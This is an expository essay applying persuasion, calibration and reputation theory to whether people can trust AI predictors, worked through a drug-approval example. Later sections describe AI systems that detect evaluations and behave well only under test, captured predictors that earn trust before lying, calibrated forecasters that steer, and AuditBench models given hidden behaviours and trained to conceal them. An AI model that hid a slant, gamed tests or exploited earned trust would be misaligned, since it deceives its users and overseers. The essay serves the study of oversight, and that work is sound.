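*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces a method that the receiver can't fully trust. The setup is the capture model with tampering probability *q*, except that the sender also designs the clean method and, when tampering, learns the state and can choose any report.

In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, the firm earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 on a large investment and 1/4 on a small one. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it believes the economy is at least 75% likely to be good, no investment if it believes this is at most 25% likely, and a small one in between. A large investment is worth 2 to the leader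 and a small one is worth 1. She commissions a report from the central bank and announces how the bank will produce it, but the bank may give in to her pressure and publish whatever she likes.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report gives good news in three-quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. After good news, the firm thinks a good economy is 75% likely and makes a large investment. After bad news, it thinks a good economy is 25% likely but still makes a small investment. Each kind of news comes half the time, so the leader's average payoff is 3/2. The firm's expected payoff is 1/4, the same as it would earn from a small investment without any report.

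Suppose *q* is 1/3. If the leader announced the same report, good news would appear in five-sixths of good economies and half of bad ones, because she would always choose good news when the bank gave in. After good news, the firm would put the chance of a good economy at only 62.5%, too low for a large investment. So she has to announce a report that reveals the state. Good news then appears in every good economy and in the third of bad ones where the bank gives in, which raises the firm's belief to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. The firm makes a large investment after good news, which is two-thirds of the time, and none otherwise. The leader gets 4/3 and the firm gets 1/3.

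If *q* is 35%, even a fully revealing report raises the firm's belief only to 74% after good news. The firm would then make a small investment after good news and none after bad news. The leader does better if the bank reveals nothing, because the firm then always makes a small investment. She gets 1, and the firm's payoff is again 1/4.

| Tampering probability *q* | Leader's best report | Leader's payoff | Firm's payoff |
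|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25% | Leaves the firm at 75% or 25% | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 30% | Sometimes also reveals that the economy is bad | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | Reveals the state whenever the bank holds out | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| above 1/3 | Reveals nothing | 1 | 1/4 |

Suspicion of up to 25% does not make the leader worse off, because she can announce a more informative report and her own interference dilutes it back to the one she wanted.

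### Why a little distrust can help the receiver

The firm does best when *q* is 1/3, the highest level at which the leader can still persuade it. When the bank is fully credible, bad news still leaves a 25% chance that the economy is good, so the firm keeps investing a little. As credibility falls, the leader has to make bad news clearer to keep her good news believable, so the firm avoids some bad investments. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. They show that, apart from coincidental cases, it happens at some priors and levels of credibility whenever a fully credible sender would want to blur bad news in this way.

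The drug committee gains nothing from mistrust, because it has only two options. Under the builder's best method, only harmful drugs get a "harmful" verdict, so the builder has no vagueness to give up. To keep the committee exactly 90% confident that a drug with a "safe" verdict is safe, the builder needs four in nine harmful drugs to get that verdict, through the method and the tampering combined. If *q* is 10%, the announced method can pass 38% of harmful drugs. If *q* is 30%, it can pass 21%. The announced method becomes more accurate as trust falls, but the committee's payoff stays at zero. A committee that could also approve a drug for limited use would be more like the firm, and mistrust might help it.

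A builder may announce a very accurate method because users suspect tampering, and the tampering may cancel out the extra accuracy.

### Why persuasion can fail all at once

When *q* rises past 1/3, the leader's payoff drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1. The builder loses more when *q* passes 4/9, because even a perfect announced method then can't get the committee to 90%, and approvals fall from 89% to zero. In the last section, the value of a fixed predictor shrank gradually as *q* rose to 4/9. Here the builder keeps the committee exactly at its threshold, so a slight increase in suspicion changes every decision.

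Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility whenever commitment is worth anything to the sender. It rarely happens as soon as credibility becomes imperfect, though. An immediate collapse is possible only if the receiver must rule out some state completely before taking the sender's favourite action. A 2019 draft of their paper gives an example in which the firm makes a very large investment only if it is certain the economy is good. Any *q* above zero makes certainty impossible, and the leader's payoff falls by 85%. A user who acts only when certain is in the same position as this firm.

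The draft also lets credibility vary with the state. In a version where the sender addresses a whole population, she most wants the report to be immune to influence when the news is bad. In the drug case, tampering matters only when the drug is harmful. A builder with limited resources for safeguards should use them on the cases where the news is bad. If the sender can buy credibility, a slight rise in its cost never causes a large drop in her payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues take this to suggest that collapses come from rigid institutions.

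### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

These results assume that the sender cares only about the receiver's action. That assumption fits a manufacturer who profits from each approval, but it fits a developer less well if the developer also loses customers over wrong answers.

Min (2021) drops this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, he finds that a higher probability of commitment never makes the sender worse off, and that in Crawford and Sobel's uniform-quadratic game any positive probability makes both sides strictly better off than cheap talk does.

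Suppose, for example, that the representative's bias is 0.3, so cheap talk conveys nothing and the committee's expected squared error is 0.0833. The representative announces a method that reports the exact dose if it is below 0.05 and otherwise says "higher". The method runs with 50% probability, and otherwise the representative chooses what to say. A representative who can choose will always say "higher", because the committee then sets a dose of about 0.51, which is closer to what the representative wants than any dose below 0.05. The committee can therefore believe the low reports. Its expected squared error falls to about 0.0775, and the representative's expected loss falls by the same amount.

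The results also assume that the receiver's *q* is common knowledge. If the builder misjudges *q*, the advice can fail even when the predictor is good enough to be useful. Suppose the builder thinks the committee's *q* is 20% and announces a method that passes 31% of harmful drugs. If the committee's *q* is really 40%, a "safe" verdict leaves it only 87% sure the drug is safe, which is not enough, and it refuses every drug. A perfectly accurate method would have got the safe drugs approved.

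The hardest condition for a developer to meet is that the method must be public and binding. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. To publish a drug trial in a major medical journal, researchers must register it before they enrol anyone, and a study that departs from its registered design is invalid. A published prior would bind a developer in the same way only if outsiders could confirm that the deployed predictor used it. As the Grok incident showed, an internal review process can't guarantee that. Calibration tests, which compare a predictor's probabilities with what happened, are another way to hold a developer to an announcement.

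Even with registration, a company can run further trials that nobody knows about. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a finding that only about 41% of the trials due to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. In the paper's model, a sender commits to one public experiment, then privately runs others and discloses only the results the sender likes. A builder could do much the same by publishing one predictor, privately training others with different priors, and quoting whichever favours the drug.

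If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender loses nothing by being able to run them. The sender can fill every slot with an uninformative experiment and disclose them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. If the receiver is unsure enough of the number, the sender may get less than they would under full commitment. This happens when the best public method leaves the receiver at a middling belief that further good news could raise to a better action. Because the sender would always be tempted to look for more good news, the receiver treats silence as a bad sign. The problem does not arise for the committee with two options, because the builder has nothing to add once the committee is at 90%. It does arise for the firm, which still makes a small investment after bad news. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which a sender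 who chooses which experiment to disclose still achieves the full-commitment outcome, because the receiver allows for the choice.

*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who investigates in secret instead of announcing a method, and who can verify only some claims. If the sender can prove at least some news more favourable than the receiver's prior belief, the receiver reads every message as sceptically as possible and learns everything the sender found out, so the sender can influence the receiver only by avoiding finding some things out. If the sender can't prove any such news, they can do no better than learn and convey nothing. The receiver does best when only the strongest claim is verifiable. A committee might therefore accept proof that a drug is certainly safe and treat every weaker claim as unproven, which gives the builder a reason to investigate fully.

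*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people seem to respond to commitment roughly as the theory predicts, though some do not.

### When the two sides start from different priors

The prosecutor and the judge agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. Alonso and Câmara extended the theory in 2016 to senders and receivers whose priors differ, as is usual when a builder and a committee disagree about new drugs.

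The committee's own prior determines which methods it will follow. If it thinks the odds that a drug is safe are 4 to 1, the most permissive method it will follow passes four in nine harmful drugs, whatever the builder believes. The builder's prior determines how much they expect to gain from using that method instead of a perfectly accurate one. A builder who shares the committee's prior expects 89% of drugs to be approved instead of 80%. One who sincerely believes the odds are 36 to 1 expects 98.5% instead of 97.3%, so they have little reason to hide anything. One who privately thinks half the drugs are harmful expects 72% instead of 50%.

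A committee should therefore worry less about a builder who is too enthusiastic than about one who knows the drugs are worse than people think. An enthusiast's slanted prior still does harm if hidden, but an enthusiast loses little by publishing it.

### Supplying the hypotheses

In the theories so far, both sides agree on what the evidence means, even if they start from different priors. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who changes how others interpret evidence that everyone can already see. Of these theories, theirs comes closest to describing the choice of a hypothesis space.

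In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks one unknown success rate governs all five, and who initially considers every rate equally likely, predicts that the next company will succeed with probability 57%. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that view, the prediction is 80%. The investor compares how probable the record is under each story. The probability is 1.7% with a single rate and 8.3% with a change, so the investor believes the entrepreneur, even if the success rate never changed.

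The persuader is limited by the need to explain the data at least as well as the receiver's own model, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call the default. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any claim after the data is its prior multiplied by the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the data under the persuader's story. The probability in the numerator can't exceed 1, and the one in the denominator can't be lower than under the default. So

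probability of the claim after the data ≤ prior probability of the claim ÷ probability of the data under the default

Suppose an investor thinks 20% of managed funds are good, and that a good fund has high returns 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time. High returns then have a probability of 35%, and seeing them raises the investor's belief that a fund is good to 43%. If a broker claims that only good funds ever have high returns, those returns would have a probability of at most 20%, so the investor finds the original view more convincing. The broker can raise the investor's belief to at most 0.2/0.35, or 57%, which is still enough if the investor buys at 50%. If only 10% of funds are good, the limit is 33%, and the broker cannot persuade the investor to buy.

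This protects receivers whose models already explain the data well. The limit is looser when the data is detailed or noisy, because such data is improbable under any honest model. In the drug example, late liver injuries have a probability of 16% under the full set of hypotheses and 10% without the slow-harm hypothesis. A committee that compared the two would keep the full set. But a builder could claim that late injuries are a harmless effect that appears in 90% of trials of safe drugs and only 10% of trials of harmful ones. Under that claim, the probability of the injuries is 74%, and the probability that the drug is safe rises to 97%.

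Having the true model available is therefore not enough. A second persuader may not help either, because both will compete to make the data look unsurprising, and unsurprising data gives the receiver no reason to change their mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that with two or more persuaders and a receiver open to any story, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver keeps their prior beliefs. They also report that their main results hold if receivers demand a better fit from more biased persuaders.

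Data that the persuader can't reinterpret does help. Suppose the committee has one earlier trial of a drug now known to be safe, and that trial showed no late injuries. That result has a probability of 90% under the full hypotheses and 10% under the builder's story. The evidence from both trials together has a probability of 14% under the full hypotheses and 7% under the builder's story, so the committee rejects the story.

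In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the persuader sees the data before choosing a story. A builder who must publish a hypothesis space in advance can't do that, but Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who doesn't know what the receiver will observe and can offer several interpretations at once. The builder could publish the story about harmless injuries alongside another in which safe drugs never cause late injuries and harmful ones cause them 60% of the time. If injuries appear, the first story fits best and the committee becomes 97% confident that the drug is safe. If none appear, the second fits best, giving that result a probability of 88% against 84% under the full hypotheses, and the committee becomes 91% confident, so it approves every drug whether or not injuries appear.

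No single announced method could do this to a committee that updates by Bayes' rule, because the committee's beliefs would have to average 80% across the possible results. That constraint no longer holds if the committee chooses which story to believe based on the result. The committee can restore the constraint by fixing one set of hypotheses, with a weight on each, before it looks at the trial.

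## Can tests and track records restore trust?

A committee that doubts a predictor can record its forecasts and their outcomes, then test whether it is *calibrated*. For example, events that a calibrated predictor gives a 90% chance happen nine times in ten.

### Estimating the slant from the record

Suppose the predictor gave 40 drugs a 90% chance of being safe, and the committee later learns that 20 of them are. The reported odds were 9 to 1 and the actual odds were 1 to 1, so the slant multiplies the odds by nine. If that factor is the same for all new drugs, the committee can correct later reports by dividing the reported odds by nine.

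A few outcomes are enough to reveal a slant this large. If a calibrated predictor rates ten drugs at 90%, the chance that five or fewer are safe is below two in a thousand. Measuring the slant takes more data, because after 40 drugs the factor by which it multiplies the odds could still be between about 5 and 17. Even so, 40 outcomes remove most of the doubt that matters, raising the weight on the corrected report in the shrinkage rule from 0.8 to about 0.98. A slight slant is much harder to detect. If it raises the odds by only a fifth, turning an honest 88% into 90%, the committee would need more than a thousand outcomes to tell it from chance.

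Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, ran this kind of check on the property website Redfin. Redfin labelled a home "hot" if its algorithm gave the home at least a 70% chance of having an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. Redfin's claim therefore overstated the odds by a factor of at least two. They could check this without seeing the algorithm, which is a trade secret.

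### Gaps in the record

The drug committee learns how a drug turns out only if it approves the drug. Antler and Bachi (2026), in *Naive calibration*, show how this can mislead someone who estimates a constant bias from past cases. In their example, an entrepreneur invests in projects whose revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each revenue estimate is either exactly right or a random number from the same range. The estimates are therefore correct on average, but the entrepreneur doesn't know this and sees results only for projects that went ahead.

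Suppose a project costs 0.4 and the estimate is right 60% of the time. If the entrepreneur accepts every project estimated above 0.4, the accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.70 and an average revenue of 0.62. The estimates seem 0.08 too high, so the entrepreneur raises the cutoff to 0.48. Among the projects above that cutoff, the estimates seem 0.096 too high, so the entrepreneur raises it again. The cutoff eventually settles at 0.5, with a perceived bias of 0.1, whereas someone who knew how the estimates worked would accept any project estimated above 0.33.

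The entrepreneur mistakes random error for a constant bias. The records contain only high estimates, which are more likely to be too high by chance. The entrepreneur could avoid the mistake by calculating the average revenue separately for each level of estimate. Antler and Bachi find that the perceived bias persists even when nearly everyone else who adds to the records understands the estimates.

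The drug committee should likewise check each reported probability separately. If the predictor's only fault is a ninefold slant, every level will show the same factor of nine, even if the committee approved only the highest-rated drugs. But a slant towards "harmful" could last indefinitely, because the committee would refuse the drugs that could reveal it. The committee could approve a few of them as an experiment, but approving a drug with an even chance of being safe loses 4 on average, so 40 such approvals would lose 160 on average.

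Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful for a track record. If someone asks whether a drug causes cancer after thirty years, the builder will probably have replaced the predictor long before anyone can score its answer.

A large track record can hide a slant that affects only a few topics. Suppose the predictor has rated 2,000 drugs at 90%, and the rating is accurate for all except 20 from one company, which each have only a 50% chance of being safe. About 89.6% of all the drugs are then safe, and chance alone commonly shifts that share by 0.7 points. If the committee checks that company separately, it finds about ten safe drugs out of 20, a result that a calibrated predictor would get less than once in 100,000 times. But by then the committee has approved ten harmful drugs, for a net loss of 80. If the company has only one important drug, the committee has no record to check.

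### A calibrated forecaster that steers

Even a complete record can't show that a forecaster has reported everything it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a sender who repeatedly forecasts an event to a receiver who knows nothing about the process behind it. The receiver groups past forecasts by the probability stated and compares each probability with how often the event happened when it was stated. The sender passes if the average gap, weighted by how often each probability was used, is within a margin that shrinks as data accumulates. The receiver believes a sender who passes, and a sender who fails incurs a penalty.

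In one example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 80%. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster says only 60% or 40%. On a ten-day record, both pass a test that compares forecasts with how often it rained. It rained on three of the five days when the vaguer forecaster said 60%, and on two of the five when the forecast was 40%. A forecaster who says 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one fails.

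Jain and Perchet prove that a sender can pass a calibration test in the long run by pooling honest forecasts in any way that keeps the average right. For example, if 80% days and 20% days are equally common, the sender can say 60% on two-thirds of the 80% days and one-third of the 20% days, and the event will happen on 60% of those days. The sender can't pass by claiming more certainty than the honest forecasts have.

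This leaves a lot of room for steering. Suppose 100 of 200 drugs have a 95% chance of being safe, the other 100 have a 65% chance, and a predictor can distinguish the two groups. The predictor's builder wants approvals, and the committee approves drugs at 90% or above.

| Predictor | Report | Drugs with that report | Safe drugs among them | Committee's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 100 | 95 | 50 |
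| Honest | 65% | 100 | 65 | 0 (refuses) |
| Steering | 90% | 120 | 108 | 0 |
| Steering | 65% | 80 | 52 | 0 (refuses) |

The steering predictor moves 20 of the weaker drugs into the better group and labels the whole group "90%". Both of its reports are exactly calibrated, but it gets 20 more drugs approved and the committee loses everything it would have gained from honest advice. A score that also rewards precision, such as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, would be slightly worse for the steering predictor than for an honest one (0.145 against 0.138). But the committee couldn't tell that 0.145 was poor unless it knew a better score was possible.

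If the penalty for failing the calibration test is high enough, a well-informed sender can earn as much in the long run as it would by committing to a method in advance, as the prosecutor does, but no more. Jain and Perchet conclude that calibration can substitute for commitment. The sender gets the benefits of commitment without having to publish anything.

They also describe a financial platform that earns more when users spend longer on it. Each day the market has either a 5% or a 95% chance of being in its good state. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users searching for more information. For some weights on reputation and user time, the platform does best to report only 15% or 85%. It swaps the two forecasts one time in nine, for example reporting 85% when the chance is 5%. The more it values its reputation, the more precise its forecasts become.

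A forecaster can even pass a calibration test without knowing anything. Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that an uninformed forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts for any process. In the drug example, a predictor that always answered "80%" would pass, since four in five drugs are safe. A predictor that leaves out slow liver damage would also pass if its builder adjusted its answers to match the record. It would give every drug 80%, including drugs that may cause late injuries, whose real chance of being safe is 50%.

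Calibration still limits the harm. Jain and Perchet show that a receiver who always acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as one who always takes the same action. The steered committee gets 0, which is what it would get by refusing every drug. A calibrated sender can therefore make its advice worthless but, unlike a sender with a hidden slant, can't leave the receiver worse off than having no advice.

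A receiver who judges the sender by results instead of calibration isn't necessarily safer. Jain and Perchet consider receivers who learn from results and mostly avoid actions that have earned much less than others. A well-informed sender can earn at least as much against them as under the calibration test, and sometimes more.

### Who gains when miscalibration is costly?

Guo and Shmaya study a platform that loses money or reputation in proportion to the gap between its claims and what is true on average, and they vary the size of this penalty. Customers can't see the platform's algorithm. Without a penalty, its claims are cheap talk, and customers who were inclined to refuse still don't buy. If the penalty is high enough, the platform earns as much as it would if it could commit to a method.

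Their results imply that the drug builder does best with two reports, "90%" and "certainly harmful". The builder is tempted to move extra harmful drugs into the 90% group because each one might be approved, but each also adds 0.9 to the total miscalibration. If the penalty per unit of miscalibration equals half an approval, the builder loses 0.45 of an approval for each drug moved. The committee must therefore approve no more than 45% of the drugs rated at 90%, or the builder would cheat. Once the penalty reaches about 1.1 approvals per unit, the committee can approve them all.

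The builder gains from a higher penalty because more drugs get approved, but the committee still gains nothing, just as it does under the builder's best announced method. In the costly-lying models of Kartik and others, a high penalty pushes reports towards the whole truth because the sender has to name the state. Here the sender names a probability, which can be true of a group of drugs even if it doesn't show how they differ.

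A platform with a low penalty may make more extreme claims, because cheating on them creates a larger gap between the claim and the truth. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel less than 1% of bookings. Two customers whose bookings were cancelled by the same superhost could reasonably suspect that the label was wrong.

The platform's language can also be miscalibrated without misleading anyone. In another of their examples, a platform calls a product certain to be good when the true chance is 50%. The customer knows the true chance and buys anyway, because 50% is high enough. A finding like the one about Redfin therefore shows that a label is inflated, but not that it misleads buyers.

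### Building a reputation in order to use it

A track record may not be a representative sample of how a predictor behaves, because an adviser who knows that people are watching may behave well only while the record is being made. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

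Suppose the committee will ask a predictor about two drugs, and the second matters ten times as much to everyone. A clean predictor never makes mistakes. There is a 10% chance that someone who profits from approvals controls the predictor and can choose each answer. The committee finds out whether the first drug was safe before it asks about the second.

If the first drug is harmful, the captor could call it safe and earn 1, but this would expose them and the committee would refuse the second drug. By telling the truth, they give up 1 now and keep the chance to earn 10. So they answer honestly about the first drug and call the second safe whether or not it is. A clean predictor would have given the same first answer, so the committee learns nothing from it about whether the predictor is captured, and *q* is still 10%. The committee follows the second verdict and loses 90 if the predictor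 is captured and the drug is harmful.

If the second drug were worth less than 1 to the captor, the captor would lie about the first and would be found out if it proved harmful. Good behaviour is therefore convincing evidence only if a captor would have gained more by misbehaving than by staying trusted. A thousand correct answers about minor drugs may be little evidence that the answer about a major one is correct.

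The captor's hope of gaining from a later lie can still help the committee early on. Suppose *q* is 60%, which is high enough for the committee to ignore a predictor that it will consult only once. If the more valuable drug is still to come, there is an equilibrium in which the captor lies about a harmful first drug only about 47% of the time. The first "safe" verdict is then reliable enough to act on, and the advice is worth about 0.3. If the predictor correctly calls the first drug harmful, *q* falls to 4/9, and the committee approves the second drug one time in ten. That approval rate makes lying now and waiting equally attractive to the captor.

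A predictor with a fixed prior can't build trust on minor drugs in order to mislead the committee about a valuable one. If its prior favours all new drugs, the slant will show up in its predictions about minor drugs, and the committee can apply the same correction to major ones. But the person who sets the prior could slant it only for the most valuable drugs, or release an unslanted version, let it earn a good record, and then slant the next one. The committee should therefore keep a separate record for each version and treat a good record on minor drugs as weak evidence about major ones.

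### When honest advisers distort their reports

A good adviser can also misreport to protect their reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an adviser who is either good, sharing the listener's preferences, or bad, always wanting a higher action. The state is 0 or 1, and the adviser gets a signal about it that may be wrong. The listener chooses an action between 0 and 1, learns the state, and then consults the same adviser on a new question.

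In the last period, a good adviser reports the signal honestly and a bad one always says 1. Suppose signals are right 90% of the time. Only a good adviser reports 0, so the listener trusts that report fully and sets the action at 0.1. After a report of 1, the action is 0.9 if the adviser is certainly good, but only 0.63 if the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. Good advisers want to be thought good because the listener then responds more to their information.

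In the first period, a report of 1 makes the listener more suspicious even if it turns out to be correct, because bad advisers say 1 more often. A good adviser who sees a signal of 1 may therefore report 0. For example, suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and the listener expects good advisers to report honestly and bad ones to always say 1. By the formulas in Morris's paper, a good adviser would do better to lie if the second question mattered more than about fourteen times as much as the first. So the listener can't expect honesty, and Morris shows that if reputation matters enough, the first report conveys no information.

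According to Morris, judging advisers on what they say makes bad advisers less biased in the first period and helps the listener tell good advisers from bad ones, but it also discourages good advisers from being sincere. Any of these three effects can outweigh the others. The distortion doesn't always go in the same direction. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

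A predictor with a fixed prior doesn't adjust its reports to protect its reputation, so it will report that a drug is safe even if people suspect it of favouring the manufacturer. But reputation can still distort the reports if the developer retrains or selects predictors based on how much people trust them. If users trust favourable verdicts less because they suspect bias, the developer will tend to keep versions that give fewer of them. Those versions will underrate safe drugs, even though they have no goal of appearing impartial.

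Selecting on accuracy is better, but it rewards a predictor only for answers that someone can check. It also violates the consequence-invariance that Bengio and colleagues require if the developer uses results from deployment. Users can still keep a record of a predictor's answers and correct for the errors they find. A developer could also test candidates on a fixed set of past outcomes that did not depend on any predictor's answers, which seems compatible with consequence-invariance.

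### Why endless data may not settle the question

Repeated verdicts from a captured predictor soon stop adding evidence. More generally, if the committee doesn't know how verdicts relate to the facts, even an unlimited number of verdicts may be compatible with opposite conclusions.

Suppose a clean predictor calls a safe drug "safe" in 90% of trials and a harmful one "safe" in 10%, and a tampered predictor reverses these rates. The committee runs a very large number of trials of one drug, and 90% of the verdicts are "safe". Either the drug is safe and the predictor is clean, or the drug is harmful and the predictor is tampered. Both explanations fit this record equally well, so more trials won't help the committee choose between them. If *q* is the prior probability that the predictor is tampered, the odds that the drug is safe stay at the prior odds multiplied by (1 − *q*)/*q*. With prior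 odds of 4 to 1, the probability of safety ends up at 97% if *q* is 10% and 86% if *q* is 40%. A committee that starts with *q* at 10% approves the drug and one that starts at 40% refuses it, however many trials they share.

Even a very small initial doubt can have this effect if the data are unexpected. Suppose two committees are almost certain that the predictor is clean, but 60% of the verdicts on a drug are "safe". The drug may be safe and unusually hard to test, or it may be harmful and someone has changed about 56% of the verdicts to "safe". Both committees initially gave each explanation less than a 1% chance. If one committee thought the first explanation was three times as likely as the second, it ends up 92% sure that the drug is safe. If the other thought the reverse, it ends up 57% sure. They disagree because the data have ruled out the cases they thought likely, so their conclusions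 depend on their guesses about the unlikely ones.

They can settle the matter by submitting a drug whose safety they have established independently. In the first case, many trials of one known harmful drug would show whether the predictor is reversed, if it treats that drug like the others.

### Tests that look like real use

A system that recognises a test can behave well for as long as the test lasts. Fudenberg and Liang summarise a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which the user gives an AI tasks without revealing whether they are real or tests. If the AI has imperfect recall and the user can run enough tests, the user does as well as they would with an aligned AI. Misaligned systems either slip up eventually and are exposed, or behave well to avoid being caught.

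The less often the system lies, the more tests the user needs to catch it. If it lies about 10% of harmful drugs, 50 hidden tests with harmful drugs will catch it 99% of the time. If it lies about only 1% of them, the same 50 tests will miss it 61% of the time, and the user needs about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Hidden tests can deter lies even on questions that aren't tests. Suppose one in ten questions about harmful drugs is a test, and a captor can't tell which. Lying gains the captor 1 if the question is real, but ends the user's trust if it is a test. The captor expects to lose by lying if that trust is worth more than 9. Unlike in the two-drug example, the captor can't earn trust with an honest answer and then lie knowing it is safe.

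Restoring trust through tests depends on the system being unable to recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are becoming able to detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Imperfect recall is easier to arrange than tests the system can't recognise. The Scientist AI predictor has no memory of earlier queries, so it can't count them to work out whether testing is over.

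A predictor with a slanted prior has no reason to treat a test differently, but its builder could slant only the predictions for drugs that are unlikely to be tested. Old drugs also make poor tests because their outcomes are probably in the training data. If the evidence that a drug is harmful is 10,000 to 1, a ninefold slant only reduces the odds to about 1,100 to 1, and the predictor still gives the right answer. A good test uses drugs for which the predictor has little evidence and the tester has more evidence, such as unpublished results from a larger trial.

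### Looking for hidden behaviour directly

Auditors can also question a system to find out whether it has a hidden tendency, without knowing in advance what to look for. To measure how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created *AuditBench*, for which they planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using a milder and a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

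The auditor was another AI system, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
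| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a second AI system wrote | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The last three tools worked because a second AI system supplied a wide range of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools did. Some tools revealed useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the auditor, because it used them too little, couldn't tell evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

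These rates are averages over very different cases. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Audits are therefore least informative about models whose makers tried hardest to hide something.

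Suppose the drug committee's *q* is 10%, and an audit would find tampering 58% of the time and never accuse a clean predictor. If the audit finds nothing, *q* falls to about 4.5%. That is low enough for a committee that loses 9 on a harmful drug, but slightly too high for one that loses 99, whose limit is about 4%. Repeating the audit would help less than it would if the audits were independent, because the next audit is likely to miss the same kinds of tampering. The assumption that the audit never accuses a clean predictor is also optimistic. Every model in the main experiment had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the auditor would accuse a clean one.

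Some failed audits may be due to the models rather than the auditor. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them in its experiments. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. An auditor can't be expected to find a behaviour that rarely appears, so success rates on such models may understate how well the tools work.

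A slanted predictor could be hard to audit for a different reason. Flattery is often visible in a single reply, but to find a slant the auditor would have to compare replies, for example by submitting the same trial results twice with only the manufacturer's name changed. If the predictor gives one company's drug 90% and the other's 50%, the odds differ by a factor of nine, and the auditor can see this without waiting to learn how the drugs turn out. The companies' records might justify some of that difference, so the auditor would need to check them. This test also can't detect a slant that favours all new drugs equally. To find that, the auditor would need outcomes or an adviser without the same slant.

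## Does asking several predictors help?

A second predictor without the same slant can help the committee as well as an auditor. If two predictors' odds differ by the same factor on every new drug, the committee knows that at least one is slanted, but not which. If the two agree, the committee can trust the shared answer more than either report alone. How much more depends on whether the same person or mistake could have produced both answers.

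### What a second "safe" is worth

Suppose the committee asks two predictors that never make mistakes unless captured, and thinks each has a 5% chance of being captured by someone who always wants the verdict "safe". One "safe" verdict can multiply the odds that the drug is safe by at most 20. A harmful drug gets two "safe" verdicts only if both predictors are captured. If the captures are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, so two "safe" verdicts can multiply the odds by at most 400.

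Captures may not be independent. If two events each have probability *q* and a correlation of *ρ*, then

probability of both = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both predictors are captured is 0.0025 + 0.02375 = 0.02625, and the ceiling is only about 38. A committee that found out one predictor was captured would raise its estimate of the chance that the other was too from 5% to 52.5%.

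Asking more predictors may not help much, because their captures can be correlated. For example, the correlation would be 0.5 if a single intruder had a 1 in 39 chance of reaching every predictor at once, and each predictor otherwise had a separate 1 in 40 chance of being captured.

| Predictors that all say "safe" | Ceiling if captures are independent | Ceiling if one intruder may reach them all |
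|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 39.0 |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | 39.0 |

The second predictor protects the committee against separate captures, and after that almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared one.

The committee that loses 99 on a harmful drug needs a report that multiplies its odds by nearly 25, so a single predictor with a *q* of 5% doesn't help it. Two independent predictors raise its expected payoff by 0.75 per drug, close to the 0.8 it would gain from a predictor that was certain to be clean. The gain falls to 0.28 if the two predictors have a correlation of 0.5, and to zero at a correlation of about 0.8.

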